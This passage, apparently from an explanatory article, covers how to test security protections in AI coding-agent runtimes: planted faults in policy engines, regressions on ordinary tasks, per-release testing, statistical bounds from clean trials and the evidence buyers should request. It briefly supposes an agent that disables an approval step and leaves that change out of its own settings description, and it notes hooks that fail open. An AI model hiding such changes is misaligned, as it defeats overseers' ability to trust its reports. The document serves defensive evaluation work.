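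The same approach works on the code that implements a protection. Joshi plants one-line mistakes in a spare copy of the runtime, such as changing a retry limit from four to three, and adds a test for any mistake that the existing tests miss. Joshi also measured how many of the 62 exits in the function that runs the agent loop were reached in testing. One set of recorded scenarios reached only 16, and adding scripted failures covered the rest.

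*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind. Shaw built Oathpost, which applies one policy inside an agent's code, in front of a tool server, on the network, and in a coding agent's hook. Shaw then made 350 small changes to the policy engines, one at a time. Of the changed versions that loaded, 25 percent passed every test case. Some of those changes had no effect on behaviour, so the true share of missed faults is lower, but passing every test would still have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

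In another of Shaw's experiments, a planted fault removed the arguments from calls before the policy check. In 97 of 217 cases the decision did not change, so a test that checked only whether the call was allowed or refused would have missed the fault. The tests caught it in those cases by comparing the recorded requests.

### Run ordinary work as well

Joshi describes a change to Crewroom that hid credential files from the agent and passed a security review. Later checks showed that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the environment file at the top of its own repository. Some projects in hidden or synchronised folders had also lost access to their environment files. The review had measured only what the change blocked. Joshi's rule is now to run a fixed set of ordinary tasks with every security change and compare the checker's decisions with its earlier ones.

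Davidovich and colleagues measured how such restrictions affect task success and cost. They tested 12 combinations of model and runtime on 89 terminal tasks, first with no restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy allowed only listed network hosts, made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator rights. Under that policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

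Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under that policy because they required something it forbade. A team that runs this kind of test on its own work should separate such tasks from those where the agent missed a permitted solution. Impossible tasks need a different policy or environment, while a better model might solve the others. If a protection keeps breaking builds, developers are likely to switch it off, like the Codex user who gave the agent full access after having trouble creating files in the sandbox.

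### Repeat on every system, shell and release

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues name, so a result from that version is not evidence about the other two.

An update can also narrow a protection. Before version 2.1.260, Claude Code's strict sandbox mode applied to user-typed commands in every session. According to Anthropic, it now applies to them only in certain sessions. A company that tested only an earlier version could now be making a false claim.

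Sometimes the tests exist but nobody runs them. Crewroom can run directly or through a connection to another program, but its default test run covered only the direct mode. For the other mode, 32 recorded baselines and six test files were failing without anyone knowing. Shaw's test suite reduces this risk by returning INCOMPLETE unless each of the four places has been measured or waived by name.

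The number of combinations grows quickly. With three operating systems, two shells on each, and both interactive and scripted sessions, every release has 12 combinations to test. A scripted model makes it practical to run them all automatically.

### Joshi's self-assessment

Joshi turned the 30 decisions into a checklist and applied it to Crewroom. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. The scoring was strict, because an item failed if a single run contradicted any tested part of it. Grouping the results by the tag on each decision's main clause gives this table:

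| Tag on the main clause | Held | Did not hold | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Believed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Eight items passed the tests of their main clause but failed because another part was false. A vendor that reports only the main result of each test could therefore give a much too favourable impression.

Of the nine items on permissions and trust, three held, four failed and two were not tested. The failed items include applying prohibitions before every other check and hiding credentials from every tool. Joshi gives only the verdicts for the four failures, presumably to avoid publishing weaknesses that someone could exploit.

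The test covered one product, and its builder wrote the checklist and the scoring rule and was the only rater. The runs used a scripted model in a non-interactive mode, and most scenarios ran once. Crewroom is private and Joshi has not published the test tools, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The results provide almost no evidence about other runtimes. Since builders have reasons to score their own products generously, the 14 failures are probably more reliable than the 11 passes. The checklist is most useful as a model for vendors, because it lists failures and gaps alongside successes.

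### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester makes 90 attempts and the protection stops them all. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^90. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^90 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 0.033.

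The tester can therefore put an upper bound of about 3.3 percent on the failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that doctors with more than 30 cases use the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases. Li's figure of 4.1 percent for ShellPlan's 90 clean runs is higher because it is the top of a two-sided interval.

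The next table gives the bound for other numbers of trials. The last column shows what a failure rate equal to the bound would mean over 1,000 later attempts.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound | Chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 90 | 3.3% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

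Even 3,000 clean trials can't rule out a rate at which a failure within the next 1,000 attempts is more likely than not.

These bounds also require the trials to be independent and representative of future use. If a runtime always makes the same decision about the same command, running that command 90 times counts as one trial. Ninety attacks that a tester invented are not a random sample of what users will encounter, and attackers don't choose at random either, so stopping all 90 gives no upper bound on the failure rate in future use.

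Hand-built tests tend to miss cases their writers didn't think of. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes testing a blocklist with commands written to match its patterns. Such a test can confirm that the patterns work but can't find a dangerous command that the list omits. The paper therefore calls this conformance testing, not an evaluation of effectiveness in the field.

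Shaw's 186 hand-written cases missed a defect that five of 1,360 generated cases exposed. An unusual argument value prevented the coding agent's hook from checking the policy, and in sessions set to fail open, the hook did not stop the call. Generated cases cover more possibilities, but like hand-written ones, they aren't a sample of real use.

Bishop (2015), of the safety consultancy Adelard, gives a simple way to account for doubt about the assumptions. In the worst case, the system always fails if they are wrong. If the tester is 95 percent sure that the 90 trials were independent and representative, the worst-case failure rate is

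0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.033 ≈ 0.081,

or about 8 percent. More trials would reduce only the second part of the sum, so beyond a certain point it is better to spend the effort on checking how the trials were chosen.

### What a proof adds

A proof covers every case in its set, including cases nobody has tried and cases an attacker would look for. Its conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions are true. ShellPlan's theorems, for example, depend on assumptions about how `grep` and `sort` behave. In Bishop's calculation, a correct proof reduces the second part of the sum to zero but does not remove the chance that an assumption is wrong.

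Testing is still necessary after a proof, but its scope is narrower. The tester can check whether the code matches the model in the proof, whether the programs behave as the proof requires, and whether the operating system enforces its limits on the machines in use. If an effect that was proved impossible occurs anyway, at least one of these conditions does not hold or the proof contains a mistake.

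### Evidence to ask for

A buyer or reviewer should ask for the test records as well as the conclusion. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, requires each record to include the versions of the test suite and the product, the configuration, the environment, the cause of any error and evidence files. It also warns against reporting different levels of checking as a single pass. For a sandbox, this means reporting separately whether the settings file is valid, whether the sandbox starts and whether it blocks a write.

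The reviewer also needs to know exactly what the vendor tested. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a description that includes the model's version, the permission mode, the rules and their order of precedence, and which parts can change and who can authorize the changes. If the runtime generates this description, an agent that can disable an approval step might also be able to leave that change out of the description, so a copy of the settings made outside the agent's control is better evidence.

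| Ask for | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The claim, with its actions, assumptions, effect and versions | What would count as a failure |
| A list of routes, including those not tested | Where the claim has no evidence behind it |
| Test records with full settings | Whether the vendor tested the configuration the buyer will use |
| Results with each protection turned off | Whether the tests can detect a broken protection |
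| File or kernel records from outside the runtime | Whether the effect was absent, whatever the runtime reported |
| Results on ordinary tasks | Whether developers are likely to leave the protection on |
| Results for each system, shell and release | Where the claim applies, and whether an update has changed it |
| For a failure rate, the number of trials and how the vendor chose them | Whether an upper bound is justified |
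| For a proof, its assumptions and the tests of them | What could make the guarantee false in practice |
| A repeat of the tests by someone outside the company | How far the result depends on the builder's judgement |

A buyer who has time to examine only one of these should probably choose the results with each protection turned off. Without those results, the buyer can't tell whether the tests would pass no matter what the runtime did.
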